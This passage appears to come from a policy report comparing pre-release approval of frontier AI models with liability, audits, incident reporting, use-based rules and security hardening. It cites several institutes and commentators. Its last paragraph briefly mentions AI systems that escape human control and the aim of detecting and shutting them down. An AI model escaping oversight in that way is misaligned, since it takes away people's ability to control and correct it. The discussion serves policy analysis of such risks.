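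Some protections against industry influence are simple. FINA's successor bars its swimwear expert from having ties to manufacturers, or having had any in the five years before appointment, as Spurrell notes. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants compulsory industry fees so that a regulator does not depend on companies' goodwill. According to The Decoder, Anthropic proposes a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to developers, to stop developers from choosing the most lenient one. The assignment matters more than the rating, because an evaluator that needs its client's approval to get more work has a reason to be lenient.

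Castro also fears that approval would turn technical decisions into political ones, because the government could delay the next model of a company that had offended it. In 2026, many people suspected that this had happened in a different way, without any formal approval law. Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, opposes FDA-style approval. But he considers the government's improvised controls worse in some respects, because a formal process would require public reasons and a way to appeal. His argument supports a statute that limits officials' powers, whether or not it requires approval for every model.

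False assurance is harder to prevent. Customers may drop their own precautions when a model has an official certificate. The authority can state which dangers it tested for, but many people will see only the word "approved". But customers would hear reassuring claims from developers even without official approval, and an authority could at least forbid developers to suggest that a test for hacking also covered medical advice.

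### Liability, audits, reports and rules on use

Opponents of approval may still want AI companies to be regulated, for example through liability law, which lets a company choose its own precautions and makes it pay for harm after it occurs. Companies do not have to wait for permission, and the approach works well for many ordinary harms. After a rare disaster, however, the company may be unable to pay the victims.

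Suppose a developer worth $100 billion releases a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million. Spending $500 million to remove the risk would be worthwhile for society but not for the company. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap only if an insurer could cover such a loss. The AI Now Institute adds that action after a harm often comes too late to repair it, whereas review before sale makes the manufacturer prove its product is safe.

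Audits let outsiders examine how a company handles risk across all its models. The AI Now Institute thinks financial regulation, which deals with risks that spread through a system, may suit foundation models better than drug approval. But banks face far more scrutiny than AI developers. Carpenter and Ezell say there are more than 60,000 American bank examiners, while METR's team at Anthropic had six members. Periodic audits would also leave some releases unchecked, as in Illinois.

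Incident reports help regulators discover dangers they did not foresee. The Ada Lovelace Institute would require reports of near misses as well as actual harm, including from companies that build on another developer's model. It also suggests an ombudsman to record the public's complaints. Such reports could eventually supply the data that a good approval standard needs. But they are a poor first defence against harms so severe that a regulator must prevent even one.

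Rules on use regulate the application rather than the model. A medical regulator can approve a diagnostic program, and a banking regulator can restrict automated lending, without deciding whether the underlying model is safe for everything else. This approach suits most everyday uses of AI, because the regulator knows the purpose and the organisation responsible, but it does nothing about someone who secretly uses a model to attack a bank.

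Carpenter and Ezell point out that these methods can exist alongside approval, as they do for medicines, where doctors, courts and safety reports help to control a drug after the FDA has approved it. The alternatives impose a burden only where a problem arises or a company carries out a risky activity, so approval should have to offer something they lack. The best argument for approval is that it can prevent severe harm that nobody could repair or compensate for afterwards, but this argument is strong only where testers can detect the danger.

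Castro would instead give CAISI more money for testing and safeguards, and improve the security of the systems that attackers target. Many of those systems were vulnerable before AI could attack them. Fixing them would protect against foreign and downloaded models as well as approved ones, although it could take years. Voluntary testing would still depend on companies' cooperation, and Just Security objects that it cannot bind a reckless developer or one that changes its mind.

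Similar defences exist outside computing. Anthropic recommends screening by companies that make DNA to order, which could stop someone with a dangerous design from obtaining the material, no matter which model helped with the design. It also proposes early warning systems for outbreaks and better protective equipment. Its plan for AI systems that escape human control is much less developed. The Decoder reports only a general aim of being able to detect them and shut them down.
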